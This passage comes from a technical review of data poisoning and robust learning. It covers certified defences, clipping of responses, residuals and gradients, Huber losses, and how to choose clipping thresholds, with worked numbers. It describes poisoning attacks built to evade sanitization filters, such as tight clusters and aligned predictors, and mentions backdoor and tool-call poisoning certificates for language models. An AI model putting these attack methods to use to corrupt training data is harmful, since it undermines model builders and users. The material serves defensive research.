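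A fixed defence uses a feasible set that the poisoned data can't influence. For such a defence, the method bounds the worst-case loss by the smallest value, over all models θ, of

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any feasible point),

where ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The clean loss can't exceed the loss on clean and poisoned data together, because losses are never negative. Once θ is fixed, the worst attack puts every poisoned point where θ has its largest loss, which explains the second term. An algorithm finds the smallest U by alternately picking the worst feasible point for the current model and updating the model. The points it picks also form an actual attack, so the defender can see how close the bound is to damage that an attacker could really cause.

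For the one-dimensional regression with thresholds of 3, the smallest U is 36ε/(1 + 9ε) when ε is below 1/9. At ε = 1 per cent, U is 0.33, but the squared error on clean data under the matching attack is only 0.027. Most of the 0.33 is loss on the corrupted points, which the line fits very badly. The bound is much tighter when the model can fit the poisoned points as well as the clean ones.

That was largely the case in two of the image experiments, which trained support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. With a fixed defence that used the true class centres, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4 per cent, even when the added poison was 30 per cent of the clean data. The certified limits were 7 and 10 per cent. These limits are approximate because they assume that training and test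 losses are close and that the filter removes few important clean points. Computing them also requires clean data, so they are more useful for comparing defences beforehand than for guaranteeing the safety of a model trained on suspect data.

The same defence failed on film reviews from IMDB, where adding 3 per cent poison raised the test error from 12 to 23 per cent. The dataset has 25,000 reviews but 89,527 word features, and most of the words have little to do with whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that these irrelevant words help an attacker because they enlarge the feasible set without separating the classes any better.

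A data-dependent defence estimates the feasible set from the training data, including any poison. Under this defence, 30 per cent poison raised the test error on the handwritten digits from 1 to 40 per cent, because the poisoned points moved the estimated class centres, which shifted the boundaries of the feasible set. Clipping thresholds estimated from corrupted prompts could fail in a similar way.

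### Attacks that pass several filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks designed to get past five filters. The filters flagged points that were far from their class centre, far from their nearest neighbours, or unusual in other ways. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data still raised a linear classifier's test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam dataset, and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews. Older attacks, which ignored filters, failed against the same defences.

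The new attacks coordinated the poisoned points and chose them to satisfy the filters' rules. A filter that removes isolated points will miss a tight cluster, since each point in it has close neighbours. Koh and colleagues also proved that, against a two-class support vector machine, two distinct points repeated as often as needed can be as effective as a more varied attack. Poisoned points do not need a high loss under the final model, so removing the points that fit worst may not help. The attacker in these tests had strong advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

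These were classification tasks, and a rise in the share of wrong labels can't be converted into a particular squared error for a regression. Filtering also differs from clipping because a filter would delete the point (1000, −1000), whereas clipping at 3 turns it into (3, −3), the most damaging point in the range for a small corrupted fraction. A filter that works can therefore handle gross errors better than clipping does. Neither removes a corrupted point that was already inside the range, so the results by Koh and colleagues are a warning about clipping too. Some estimators can withstand a small fraction of jointly corrupted predictors and responses, but they do more than apply fixed thresholds to each point.

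### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since worked on certificates proving that, for a particular training run, no attack of a stated size can change a prediction or push the error past a limit. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the certificate closest to the clipping bound. At each training step, the method computes a range that must contain every weight whatever the attacker does. One arbitrary training point could make that range infinite, so the method clips every entry of each point's gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing n points then adds at most nκ in either direction to each entry of the summed gradient, beyond the effect of removing the old points, so the allowance for bad data again grows linearly with the number of bad points.

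On household electricity data, the method gave certified ranges for a small neural network's squared error when an attacker could alter points by limited amounts. The ranges were wider when the attacker could change more points, when each point could be changed more, and when the network was larger. Larger training batches narrowed them. The ranges are guaranteed only for fixed initial weights and a fixed data order. They can also be very loose, because the method assumes the worst case for each weight separately, even if those cases require different sets of corrupted points.

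Voting ensembles give stronger guarantees by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and taking a majority vote. A corrupted point affects only one model, however extreme its values are. If the winning answer leads by 41 votes, altering 20 training points can't change the result, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, an ensemble of 3,000 models certified more predictions than Abstract Gradient Training, but it took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

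That vote count assumes that one bad label is always enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues replace this assumption with the exact number of flipped labels each model can withstand. They can compute this number efficiently for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like kernel regression. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ten such models withstood up to 26.5 per cent more label flips, at the median, than the standard vote count guaranteed for 1,000 models. The result does not cover corrupted predictors.

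In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models that write text or call software tools. They certified tool calls against changes to as much as 0.5 per cent of the dataset, but running a whole ensemble for each answer is slow.

Certificates based on differential privacy must also account for damage that adds up. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that an earlier analysis of private training ignored how sensitivity grows as an attacker changes more points. It corrects that analysis for comparison, and its own analysis certifies higher accuracy under attack than the earlier work.

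For ordinary training, the worst possible attack can so far be computed exactly only on a very small scale. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) describe the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. If the attacker can replace whole points, the method needs those points to come from a bounded range, which clipping can provide. In one experiment, they found the worst way to disrupt a linear regression on 320 medical records with 10 features, when the attacker could change 50 responses by up to 0.5 each. In a classification task with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer flipped labels. By comparison, even a head with d = 10 needs at least a few hundred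 prompts to fit its weights well.

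## Does it matter which quantity is clipped?

The choice of which quantity to clip matters a great deal. In a gradient step for linear regression, each point changes the weights in proportion to its predictor times its residual, which is the response minus the current prediction. Clipping only one factor leaves the other unbounded, and clipping only the product lets an attacker combine a small predictor with a huge residual. Clipping the two factors separately works better, especially if the residual threshold tightens as the fit improves, but it still fails when an attacker controls both the predictors and the responses.

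### Three corrupted points under different clips

The one-dimensional example has 1,000 clean points with slope 1 and x of unit variance, plus one corrupted point. The corrupted point is either (1, −1,000), which has an extreme response, (100, 0), which has an extreme predictor, or (1,000, −1,000), which has both. The table gives the fitted slope in each case. Every threshold is 3 except the one for whole gradients, which is 9, the largest product of two factors that are each at most 3.

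| Clipped quantity | (1, −1,000) | (100, 0) | (1,000, −1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.09 | −0.998 |
| Response | 0.996 | 0.09 | −0.002 |
| Residual | 0.997 | 0.70 | −0.998 |
| Predictor | 0 | 0.991 | −1.98 |
| Response and predictor | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Whole gradient | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Residual and predictor, separately | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

No single-factor clip handles all three points. Clipping only the predictor makes the last point more harmful, because it moves the point from x = 1,000 to x = 3, where its extreme response does more damage. Clipping both the response and the predictor, as NoisyHead does, limits the damage from any one of these points.

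The whole-gradient row assumes that the algorithm clips each point's gradient before averaging. Neural-network training more often clips the average gradient of a batch, as *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes. Clipping the average gives no protection if the batch is the whole dataset, because the clipped average is zero exactly where the unclipped average is zero. Training takes shorter steps but ends at the same weights.

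### Why a residual threshold can be tighter

A threshold for clipping responses has to be high enough not to clip ordinary responses, which contain signal as well as noise. Once the fit is good, clean residuals are almost entirely noise, so a threshold for clipping residuals can be much lower.

Suppose the noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker picks 5 per cent of the points at random and changes their responses to 3 or −3, whichever opposes the true slope. Clipping responses at 3 doesn't change these values, and the estimated slope falls to 0.83. Clipping residuals at 0.3 instead gives a slope of 0.987, with a squared error almost 200 times smaller.

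NoisyHead bounds the residual only indirectly, by C + RG, a bound that stays the same throughout training. As a result, privacy also requires more examples. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, point out that clipping the data and projecting the weights, which is essentially what NoisyHead does, requires on the order of p^(3/2) examples to fit p weights. They prove that clipping gradients requires only about p when the predictors are Gaussian. For a head with p = d² weights, these counts are d³ and d², the same gap as between NoisyHead and Asi and colleagues' method. The smaller count again relies on Gaussian data.

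### A clipped gradient is the gradient of a Huber loss

Take a point with residual r = y − xᵀw and loss ½r². Its gradient is −rx, which has length |r|‖x‖. Clipping the gradient to length γ has no effect while |r| is at most γ/‖x‖. For larger residuals the gradient keeps the constant length γ, so the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically. The loss with exactly this gradient is

½r² if |r| ≤ B, and B|r| − ½B² otherwise, with B = γ/‖x‖.

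This is a Huber loss in which every point has its own threshold. With γ = 9, for example, the residual threshold is 9 for a point at x = 1 but 0.09 for a point at x = 100. Brown and colleagues credit the result to Song and colleagues, who proved it in 2020 for a wider class of models.

An ordinary Huber loss uses the same B for every point, so a point can pull on the line with a force of up to B‖x‖. With B = 3 and Gaussian x's, the 1,000 clean points can together pull back with a force of at most about 2,400. A corrupted point at x = 1,000 can pull with a force of 3,000, which is more than the clean points can offset, so the line always passes within 3 units of it. Changing its response from −1,000 to −1,000,000 moves the slope from about −1 to about −1,000. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) cites the classical result that one point with a corrupted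 predictor and response can have an unlimited effect on Huber regression and on regression that minimises absolute errors.

Gradient clipping avoids this because its threshold falls as ‖x‖ grows. Clipping the residual at θ and the predictor at Θ also avoids it. This amounts to an ordinary Huber loss with threshold θ, weighted by min(1, Θ/‖x‖) to reduce the influence of points with large predictors.

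A clipped gradient is not always the gradient of a loss. *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging* (Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues, October 2026) gives the condition that, where clipping is active, the gradient must be an eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If this condition fails, following the clipped gradients around a closed loop can give a nonzero total change, which is impossible for a real loss.

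Clipped least-squares gradients are still the gradients of some loss, because each point's gradient lies along x, an eigenvector of its Hessian, xxᵀ. In ridge regression, the clipped gradients may not correspond to any loss if the algorithm adds the penalty before clipping. Each point's gradient is then −rx + λw, which is generally not an eigenvector of its Hessian, xxᵀ + λI, when there are several weights. Training may still settle at weights where the clipped gradients sum to zero, but there is no loss to monitor, and convexity no longer ensures that those weights are unique. Adding the penalty after clipping solves the problem. NoisyHead doesn't have this problem, because without noise its steps reduce the ridge loss on the clipped data.

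### Noisy labels in classification

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies the same question for classifiers. Let p now be the probability that a model gives to an example's recorded label, with the usual loss −log p. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logit (the model's score before it is converted to a probability) has size 1 − p. If the label is wrong and the model is good, p is close to 0, so the gradient's size is close to 1.

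According to Ye and colleagues, Menon and colleagues found that, for a linear model, clipping the gradient of the weights is equivalent to clipping the gradient of the logits, and that it leaves outliers with some influence. A mislabelled example still contributes a gradient at the full clipping threshold, however confidently the model contradicts its label.

Menon and colleagues instead clip the gradient with respect to p, which has size 1/p. With a threshold of τ, the loss for p below 1/τ becomes 1 − τp + log τ, which is bounded. The logit's gradient then has size τp(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p does. With τ = 2 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 without clipping and 0.5 if the logit's gradient is clipped directly at 0.5.

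The resulting loss is "partially Huberised". Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, a replication study, restate the main theoretical claim that Huberised losses fail under some label noise that partially Huberised losses withstand. Clipping the logits instead raised accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 68.36 to 86.60 per cent in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), under label noise that depended on the image.

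A loss that gives almost no weight to labels that contradict the model's confident predictions also discounts correct labels of this kind, such as those of rare cases. The equivalent in regression is a loss that gives very large residuals almost no influence. Such a loss isn't convex, which makes the best fit harder to find.

### Corrupted labels on points with small predictors

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression*, found a weakness in whole-gradient clipping that the table doesn't show. Each point's gradient is its residual times its predictor vector, so an attacker can keep the gradient short by pairing small predictors with very large residuals.

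Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 points lie at x = 0.01, and the attacker changes their responses to −900. Each of their gradients is about 0.01 × 900 = 9 in size, so clipping gradients at 9 has almost no effect. These gradients add up to about 900, which lowers the slope from 1 to 0.1. Clipping the residual at its own threshold of 3 reduces each gradient to 0.03, and the slope is 0.997. Gaussian predictors in high dimensions all have similar lengths, so this attack needs a distribution in which a fair share of the predictors are short.

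Liu and colleagues therefore clip x and the residual separately. Their algorithm repeats the step

w ← w − η₀ [ (1/n) Σ clip_Θ(xᵢ) clip_θ(xᵢᵀw − yᵢ) + noise ],

where the Gaussian noise provides differential privacy. The predictor threshold Θ is large enough to leave every clean x alone. The residual threshold θ is a multiple of the typical clean residual at the current weights, which the algorithm estimates afresh at every step from a separate part of the data. As the fit improves, θ falls, and so does the noise that privacy requires.

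### One update, term by term

In Liu and colleagues' model, yᵢ = xᵢᵀw* + zᵢ, where w* contains the true weights and zᵢ is noise with variance σ². An adversary inspects all the data, chooses a fraction α of the points and replaces their labels with anything, but cannot touch the x's. Write gᵢ for a point's gradient before clipping and g̃ᵢ for the clipped version. After one step, the error w − w* is the sum of five terms:

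- (I − (η₀/n) Σ_clean xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w − w*) is the old error after an ordinary gradient step has reduced it.
- (η₀/n) Σ_clean xᵢzᵢ comes from the noise in the clean labels.
- (η₀/n) Σ_clean (gᵢ − g̃ᵢ) is the bias from clipping clean points. The threshold θ is high enough that at most a fraction α of them have clipped residuals.
- −(η₀/n) Σ_bad g̃ᵢ is the pull of the corrupted points.
- −η₀ times the privacy noise completes the sum.

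The corrupted points have little effect on the average gradient because clipping limits each residual to θ and their x's are clean. Clean data are resilient, meaning that no small subset can dominate an average. For Gaussian x's with unit variance, the most extreme 1 per cent of points along a given direction add only about 0.029 to the average of |x| in that direction. With θ = 3σ, the corrupted labels can therefore shift the average gradient by at most about 0.09σ in any direction.

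Up to logarithmic factors, the terms from label noise, clipping and corruption are each at most about α times the sum of σ and the current error. The part that depends on the current error shrinks as the fit improves, which leaves a final error of about ασ. Because the error can rise on individual steps, a simple step-by-step argument gives only a bound of κασ, where κ is the ratio of the predictors' largest variance to their smallest. Liu and colleagues prove the ασ bound by showing that the largest error in each block of about κ steps is a constant factor smaller than in the block before.

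### The guarantee and the matching lower bound

The final result is that the mean squared prediction error, not counting the noise in new labels, is about σ²α², up to constants and logarithms. The size of the false labels doesn't matter. Nor does the number of weights p, as long as n is at least about

p/α² + √κ p/(εα).

With 10,000 weights and α = 5 per cent, the first term alone is 4 million. The theorem also requires α to be at most 10 per cent, and lower still if the predictors have heavy tails or very unequal variances. If the label noise has only k bounded moments, the error is about σα^(1 − 1/k), which is roughly 0.03σ instead of 0.01σ when α = 1 per cent and k = 4.

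No method can do much better against this adversary. Liu and colleagues prove that every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least cα²σ² for some constant c, even with unlimited data and no privacy requirement. The proof compares two situations that the adversary can make identical. For example, let α = 0.1. In the first situation, x and y are independent standard Gaussians, so the true slope is 0. In the second, y is 0.1x plus noise of variance 0.99, so y still has variance 1 but the slope is 0.1. The adversary can turn one distribution into the other by changing at most about 5 per cent of the labels. No algorithm can then tell which slope is right, so its answer must be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

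This differs from the result of Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues because the two assume different adversaries. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give every point the same chance of corruption, whatever its x, and the error from corrupted responses slowly shrinks as clean predictors accumulate. Liu and colleagues let the adversary concentrate on points with large predictors, which carry the most information about the slope.

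Their experiments used up to ten million synthetic points. When they set a random fraction of the labels to 1,000, their algorithm still did well, but none of the other methods did, including a private one that adaptively clips gradient norms. A second experiment used false labels that were hard to recognise. One of the two predictors was tiny except in a fraction α of the points, and changing the labels of those points could make its weight appear to be −1 instead of 1. The algorithm's error no longer went to zero with more data and rose with α, as the lower bound requires.

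### Why joint corruption is different

Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires clean predictors. If the adversary can also choose the predictors, it can point them all in the same direction, and the bound on the corrupted points' influence no longer holds.

With 10,000 weights and uncorrelated predictors of unit variance, a typical x has length 100. Suppose 1 per cent of the points are corrupted, with predictors of that length along one direction and residuals clipped at 3σ. Their average pull in that direction is 0.01 × 100 × 3σ = 3σ, about 35 times the limit for corrupted labels alone. The opposing pull from the clean points is at most about 2.4σ at the same threshold. The corrupted labels therefore determine the weight in that direction, even though both clips are active and every corrupted predictor has an ordinary length.

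Joint corruption is the usual case in pretraining, because most of a prompt's responses belong to its example pairs and so enter Z. The guarantee from Liu and colleagues could cover only false answers to the queries.

### Filtering the predictors before the fit

Aligned predictors are hard to spot individually, but together they inflate the variance along the attacked direction, from 1 to about 101 in the example above. Pensia and colleagues use this to make Huber regression robust to joint corruption. Their filter finds the direction in which the predictors vary most and removes points at random, favoring the removal of those far out along that direction. It repeats this until no direction has an unusually large variance. An ordinary Huber regression on the remaining points then handles the false responses.

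One stage limits the predictors' contribution to the gradient, and the other limits the residuals'. If the corrupted 1 per cent of points are allowed to add at most 0.1 to the variance in any direction, their predictors can extend only about 3.2 in that direction. With residuals limited to 3σ, their pull is then about 0.09σ, which is roughly the limit for corrupted labels alone.

The error depends on what the clean predictors look like. The table leaves out constants and the ordinary sampling error, which is about σ√(p/n), with an extra logarithm in the last two rows.

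| Clean predictors | Error from corruption | At α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | σα√log(1/α) | 0.02σ |
| k bounded moments, known covariance | σα^(1 − 1/k) | 0.03σ for k = 4 |
| Four bounded moments, covariance known only to within a factor of two | σ√α | 0.1σ |

Robust regression is harder when the covariance is unknown, and practical methods may be unable to avoid this difficulty. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, proves that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about p² examples to improve on √α in that case. For a head with d = 100, p² is 100 million.

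Other methods replace the average gradient at each iteration with a robust estimate of its mean, so that a cluster of aligned gradients has little effect. One of these is SEVER, the gradient-based outlier filter that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' stealthy attacks evaded. Pensia and colleagues note that general versions of these methods have worse error rates than the best methods designed for linear regression. For Gaussian predictors, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, and later Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2020), reached an error of σα log(1/α), or about 0.05σ at α = 1 per cent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' algorithm runs in nearly linear time if α is a fixed constant, and also works for predictors with only four bounded moments, but its guarantee holds only with constant probability.

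None of these methods is private as it stands. According to Liu and colleagues, the only algorithm in 2023 with guarantees of both privacy and robustness to joint corruption took exponential time.

Prompt summaries also fit the assumptions poorly. A filter needs many more points than weights before it can detect an unusual variance. With twice as many Gaussian points as weights, chance alone gives some direction a variance of about 2.9. The aligned attack described earlier only doubled the variance in the directions it targeted, so it would be hard to detect.

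Pensia and colleagues' analysis of the Huber fit also requires noise independent of the predictors. In pretraining, much of a prompt's residual comes from estimating the task vector from a limited number of pairs. That error and Z both grow with the length of the query. Bakshi and Prasad's method allows such dependence and an unknown covariance, but Liu and colleagues warn that methods of its type can require a lot of computation in practice.

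## How should clipping thresholds be set, and what do they cost on clean data?

A good clipping threshold is as low as possible while leaving most clean values unchanged. Lowering the threshold limits the damage corrupted points can do, but it also clips more clean data, which biases the fit. The best threshold depends on the share of corrupted data, which is usually unknown.

### The best threshold in a simple case

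In the earlier one-dimensional example, x is Gaussian with unit variance, the true slope is 1 and there is no noise. If we clip only the responses, at C, the slope fitted to clean data equals the share of responses between −C and C. In the corrupted version, an attacker picks 5 per cent of the points at random and changes each response to C or −C, whichever opposes the true slope.

| Threshold C | Slope on clean data | Slope with 5% bad responses |
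|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1 | −3.0 |

If the attacker corrupts a fraction η of the responses, the best threshold here is

C = √(2 log((1 − η)/η)).

The best clipping threshold is 2.4 at 5 per cent corruption, 3.0 at 1 per cent and 3.7 at 0.1 per cent. Small errors in the threshold matter little, since any value between 2 and 3 works almost equally well against 5 per cent corruption.

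Clipping residuals does less harm on clean data than clipping responses. If the noise in y is symmetric and independent of x, clean residuals at the true weights still average to zero after clipping, so clipping does not bias the slope and only makes the fit a little less precise. With Gaussian noise, clipping residuals at 1.345 standard deviations reduces precision about as much as losing 5 per cent of the data.

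When clipping causes bias, that bias makes up a larger share of the error as the amount of data grows. *Robust Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the condition for an average of independent samples: clipping reduces the mean squared error only if the variance it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds. Suppose a clean quantity is 100 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1. Clipping at 10 lowers the mean to 0.1 and the variance from 99 to about 1. Averaging J samples divides the variance by J but leaves the bias unchanged, so clipping reduces the error with fewer than 121 samples and increases it with more.

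### Thresholds that bad data can move

If C is set to a multiple of the responses' root-mean-square size, say three times, a single bad response can raise the threshold used to clip it. Adding (1, −1,000,000) to 1,000 clean points raises the root-mean-square response from 1 to about 31,600 and the threshold to about 95,000. Clipping then changes the bad response to about −95,000, and the slope falls from 1 to about −94. A response ten times larger would raise the threshold tenfold, so the possible damage has no limit.

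Recalculating this threshold from the clipped data cuts it to about a tenth of its previous value each round, until it settles near 3. But if more than a ninth of the responses share an extreme value, the threshold of three times the root-mean-square is always larger than that value, so the rule never clips anything.

A threshold based on the median absolute response is much less sensitive to corruption. For Gaussian responses, this median is 0.674 standard deviations, so dividing it by 0.674 estimates the standard deviation. If 10 per cent of the responses are enormous, a threshold of three estimated standard deviations rises only from 3 to 3.4 times the clean standard deviation, whereas the repeated root-mean-square rule settles at 9. With 40 per cent corrupted, the median-based threshold is still only about 6.2.

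Other quantiles let a user decide how much clean data to clip. *Robust Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* points out that a threshold at quantile q stays bounded as long as the contaminated share is below 1 − q. The 95th percentile of absolute responses is 1.96 on clean Gaussian data. It rises to 2.56 when 4 per cent of the responses are enormous, and can grow without limit if more than 5 per cent are. A threshold set there clips 5 per cent of clean data.

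*Cross-Fitted Clipped Covariance Estimation with a Data-Driven Tail-Energy Criterion* (2026) chooses a clipping level by weighing two estimates for each candidate, how much random fluctuation remains after clipping and how much of the tail clipping removes. The method needs no advance knowledge of the distribution, but it estimates covariances rather than regressions. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training across several machines, some of them faulty. The threshold in an earlier guarantee depends on the variance of the non-faulty machines' values, which is unknown, so the paper proposes a rule that updates the threshold during training.

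### NoisyHead's fixed thresholds

Bonnerjee and colleagues calculate NoisyHead's thresholds from an assumed distribution. Bad data therefore can't move them, and they reveal nothing about private prompts. The April 2025 version sets

C = √(2(1 + τ²) log(NL/κ)),

where τ² is the noise variance and κ is a constant, equal to 1 in the simulations. This is the standard estimate for the largest of NL Gaussian responses, so it clips almost no clean ones. With τ = 0 and κ = 1, it is also nearly the best threshold in the simple example above if one response in NL is bad, which is one in 2.5 million in the simulation. Against 5 per cent corruption, it would give a slope of about 0.73 instead of 0.84.

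The assumed scale of the responses has to be right. If their standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, the simulation's threshold would clip about 59 per cent of them.

The threshold for prompt summaries, G, has a more serious problem. It is about C/√L, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the prompt length L in the same way. But clean summaries don't shrink like 1/√L. The average of yᵢxᵢ stays close to w/d in a long prompt, so with w of length about √d and a query of length about 1, Z has length about

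‖w‖/d ≈ 1/√d,

however long the prompt is. Leaving out constants, G falls below this once L exceeds C²d, or about 150 pairs in the simulation's setting.

The simulation's prompts had 500 pairs, and a typical clean summary has a length of about 0.45. The paper has three slightly different forms of the extra factor in G, which give G values of about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.56. If the features and task vectors are Gaussian, clipping at these values would affect roughly half, two fifths and one fifth of the clean prompts. These figures were calculated from the 2025 formulas. Bonnerjee and colleagues do not report them, and a larger constant in front of G would change them.

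The small G seems to come from a step in the proof that bounds ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ by the largest |yᵢ| times ‖Σ xᵢ‖. This inequality isn't generally true. For the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), Σx is 0, so the bound is 0, but Σyx is 2. Random x's largely cancel when added, so their sum has length about √L, but the products yᵢxᵢ don't cancel in the same way because y changes sign along with x. A valid bound would use Σ‖xᵢ‖, which grows in proportion to L.

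This affects accuracy but not the privacy guarantee or the earlier limits on the damage from one prompt, which hold because clipping enforces G whatever its value. With G = 0.4 and a negligible ridge penalty, clipping the clean training summaries would make the finished weights about 26 per cent too large for unclipped test prompts, giving a squared error of about 0.07. With the simulation's penalty, the error would rise from 0.31 to about 0.36.

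The error grows with longer prompts, even though longer prompts should make the head better. At 50,000 pairs, G would be about 0.04, and the same penalty would shrink the weights to about 6 per cent of the right size, giving a squared error of 0.88.

A threshold of G = 1 at every prompt length would clip fewer than 1 per cent of clean prompts when d = 5. But for a fixed R, the privacy noise grows with G(C + RG), so raising G from 0.4 to 1 would make the noise about six times larger at the simulation's very large R.

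### A private estimate of residual size

Estimating a threshold during training avoids having to know the size of the residuals in advance, but it creates a privacy problem. One changed point could shift the threshold and so change how the algorithm clips every other point. Adding noise to a trimmed mean of the squared residuals isn't enough, because the amount of noise needed depends on the residual size, which the algorithm is still estimating.

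Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the current squared residuals into batches. In each batch, their algorithm drops the largest ones, a share equal to three times the assumed maximum corruption rate, and totals the rest to estimate the typical squared residual. It then sorts the batch estimates into bins whose edges double, such as ½ to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. It adds privacy noise to the number of estimates in each bin and returns the lower edge of the bin with the highest noisy count. Changing one point affects only one batch, so it can move only one estimate between bins.

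The variance estimate is rough. For clean data with Gaussian residuals of variance 1 and an assumed maximum corruption rate of 1 per cent, each batch estimate is about 0.81, and the algorithm returns 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the returned value is within a factor of four of the true variance. Their formula for the residual threshold includes a factor of 2√2, which is just enough to offset a fourfold underestimate. The threshold therefore clips at most the target share α of clean points, but it can be nearly six times higher than necessary.

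The user must still supply an upper limit on the corruption rate and a bound on how heavy the tails are. Liu and colleagues also estimate a threshold for the predictors, but that estimate doesn't need to resist corruption because they assume the predictors are clean. That assumption generally fails in pretraining, so an adaptive version of G would need a robust estimate of the predictor threshold too. In their experiments, they gave the algorithm the predictors' true total variance instead of estimating it.

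### Quantile clipping

In *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, Merad and Gaïffas (2023) set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths from the last S steps. Their algorithm processes one example at a time. The threshold is high when the weights are far from the solution and falls as the fit improves.

The theory assumes that each gradient is bad with probability η and that a bad gradient can take any value. If the algorithm could clip at the 1 − η quantile of the clean gradients, its typical error would be of order η^(1 − 1/q), where q is the number of bounded moments of the gradient noise. In linear regression, data with k bounded moments gives gradients with k/2, so the error is of order η^(1 − 2/k). At η = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 for k = 8 and 0.1 for k = 4. This dependence on η is the best possible when the noise may depend on the predictors,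 as it does in pretraining. But the bound generally also grows as the square root of the number of weights. A head with d = 100 has 10,000 weights, which multiplies the bound by 100.

The algorithm has access only to the mixture of clean and bad gradients, so Merad and Gaïffas recommend a quantile no higher than about 1 − 2η, or one half as a first guess when η is unknown. In their experiments with regression-like problems, much lower quantiles of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best. At 0.1, the algorithm shortens about nine in ten gradients to the same length, so the update depends mainly on their directions. This probably explains the robustness, since a bad gradient then has little more influence than an ordinary one.

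The experiments used linear regression with 128 weights and heavy-tailed data, and results were averaged over 100 runs. The corrupted points had either absurd values or responses generated from a false weight vector. Huber regression did badly because the predictors were corrupted too. Clipping gradients at a constant level gave useful estimates, but it was slow when training started far from the solution, and its final accuracy depended on the chosen level. Clipping at a rolling quantile was fast and accurate. In logistic regression, none of the methods came close to the true weights.

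The rolling quantile isn't private, because the threshold depends on the stored gradients. NoisyHead could adopt the idea only with something like Liu and colleagues' noisy bins, which would use up part of the privacy budget.

### Clean data with heavy tails

Clipping does more harm when clean data contains genuine extreme values. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient noise whose chance of exceeding u falls only as 1/u^a, with a between 1 and 2. Clipping gradients at level c adds a bias of order at most 1/c^(a − 1), while the mean squared error of a single clipped gradient is of order at most c^(2 − a) for a below 2. With a = 1.5, quadrupling c halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the mean squared error.

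Averaging over more steps reduces the random error but not the bias. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that, for any fixed clipping level, there are problems on which the method's loss always stays at least a certain amount above the best loss, whatever step sizes the user fixes in advance. The user can avoid this by raising the level for longer runs, in proportion to the number of steps to the power 1/a. With a = 1.5, a run eight times as long needs a level four times as high, and the guaranteed error roughly halves.

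Their experiments show the same pattern. On a one-dimensional problem with lopsided noise, runs with fixed clipping levels between 0.1 and 4 stopped improving, and those with lower levels stopped at larger errors. The error kept falling when the level rose from 2.8 for 100 steps to about 570 for a million steps.

They also ran ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients, adding noise along the direction in which the loss curved least. At low clipping levels, the error first fell and then rose again. The curvature in that direction was only about 0.019, so a bias of b in the average gradient moves the weights by b/0.019, or about 53b. The clean loss in Bonnerjee and colleagues' simulation has almost the same curvature, 0.018, so a small clipping bias there could also cause a large error in the weights.

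Symmetric noise is an exception, because clipping removes equal amounts from both sides and can leave the solution unchanged. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) uses this to prove guarantees even for noise so heavy-tailed that its mean is infinite, provided the tails are nearly symmetric. For a = 1.5 and a convex loss, its bound requires about five times as many gradient samples to halve the error, compared with eight times without the symmetry condition. The paper also notes that when the mean is finite, methods without clipping can match the older guarantees for clipped ones. Heavy tails alone are therefore not always a good reason to clip.

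### Where the benefit ends with wrong labels

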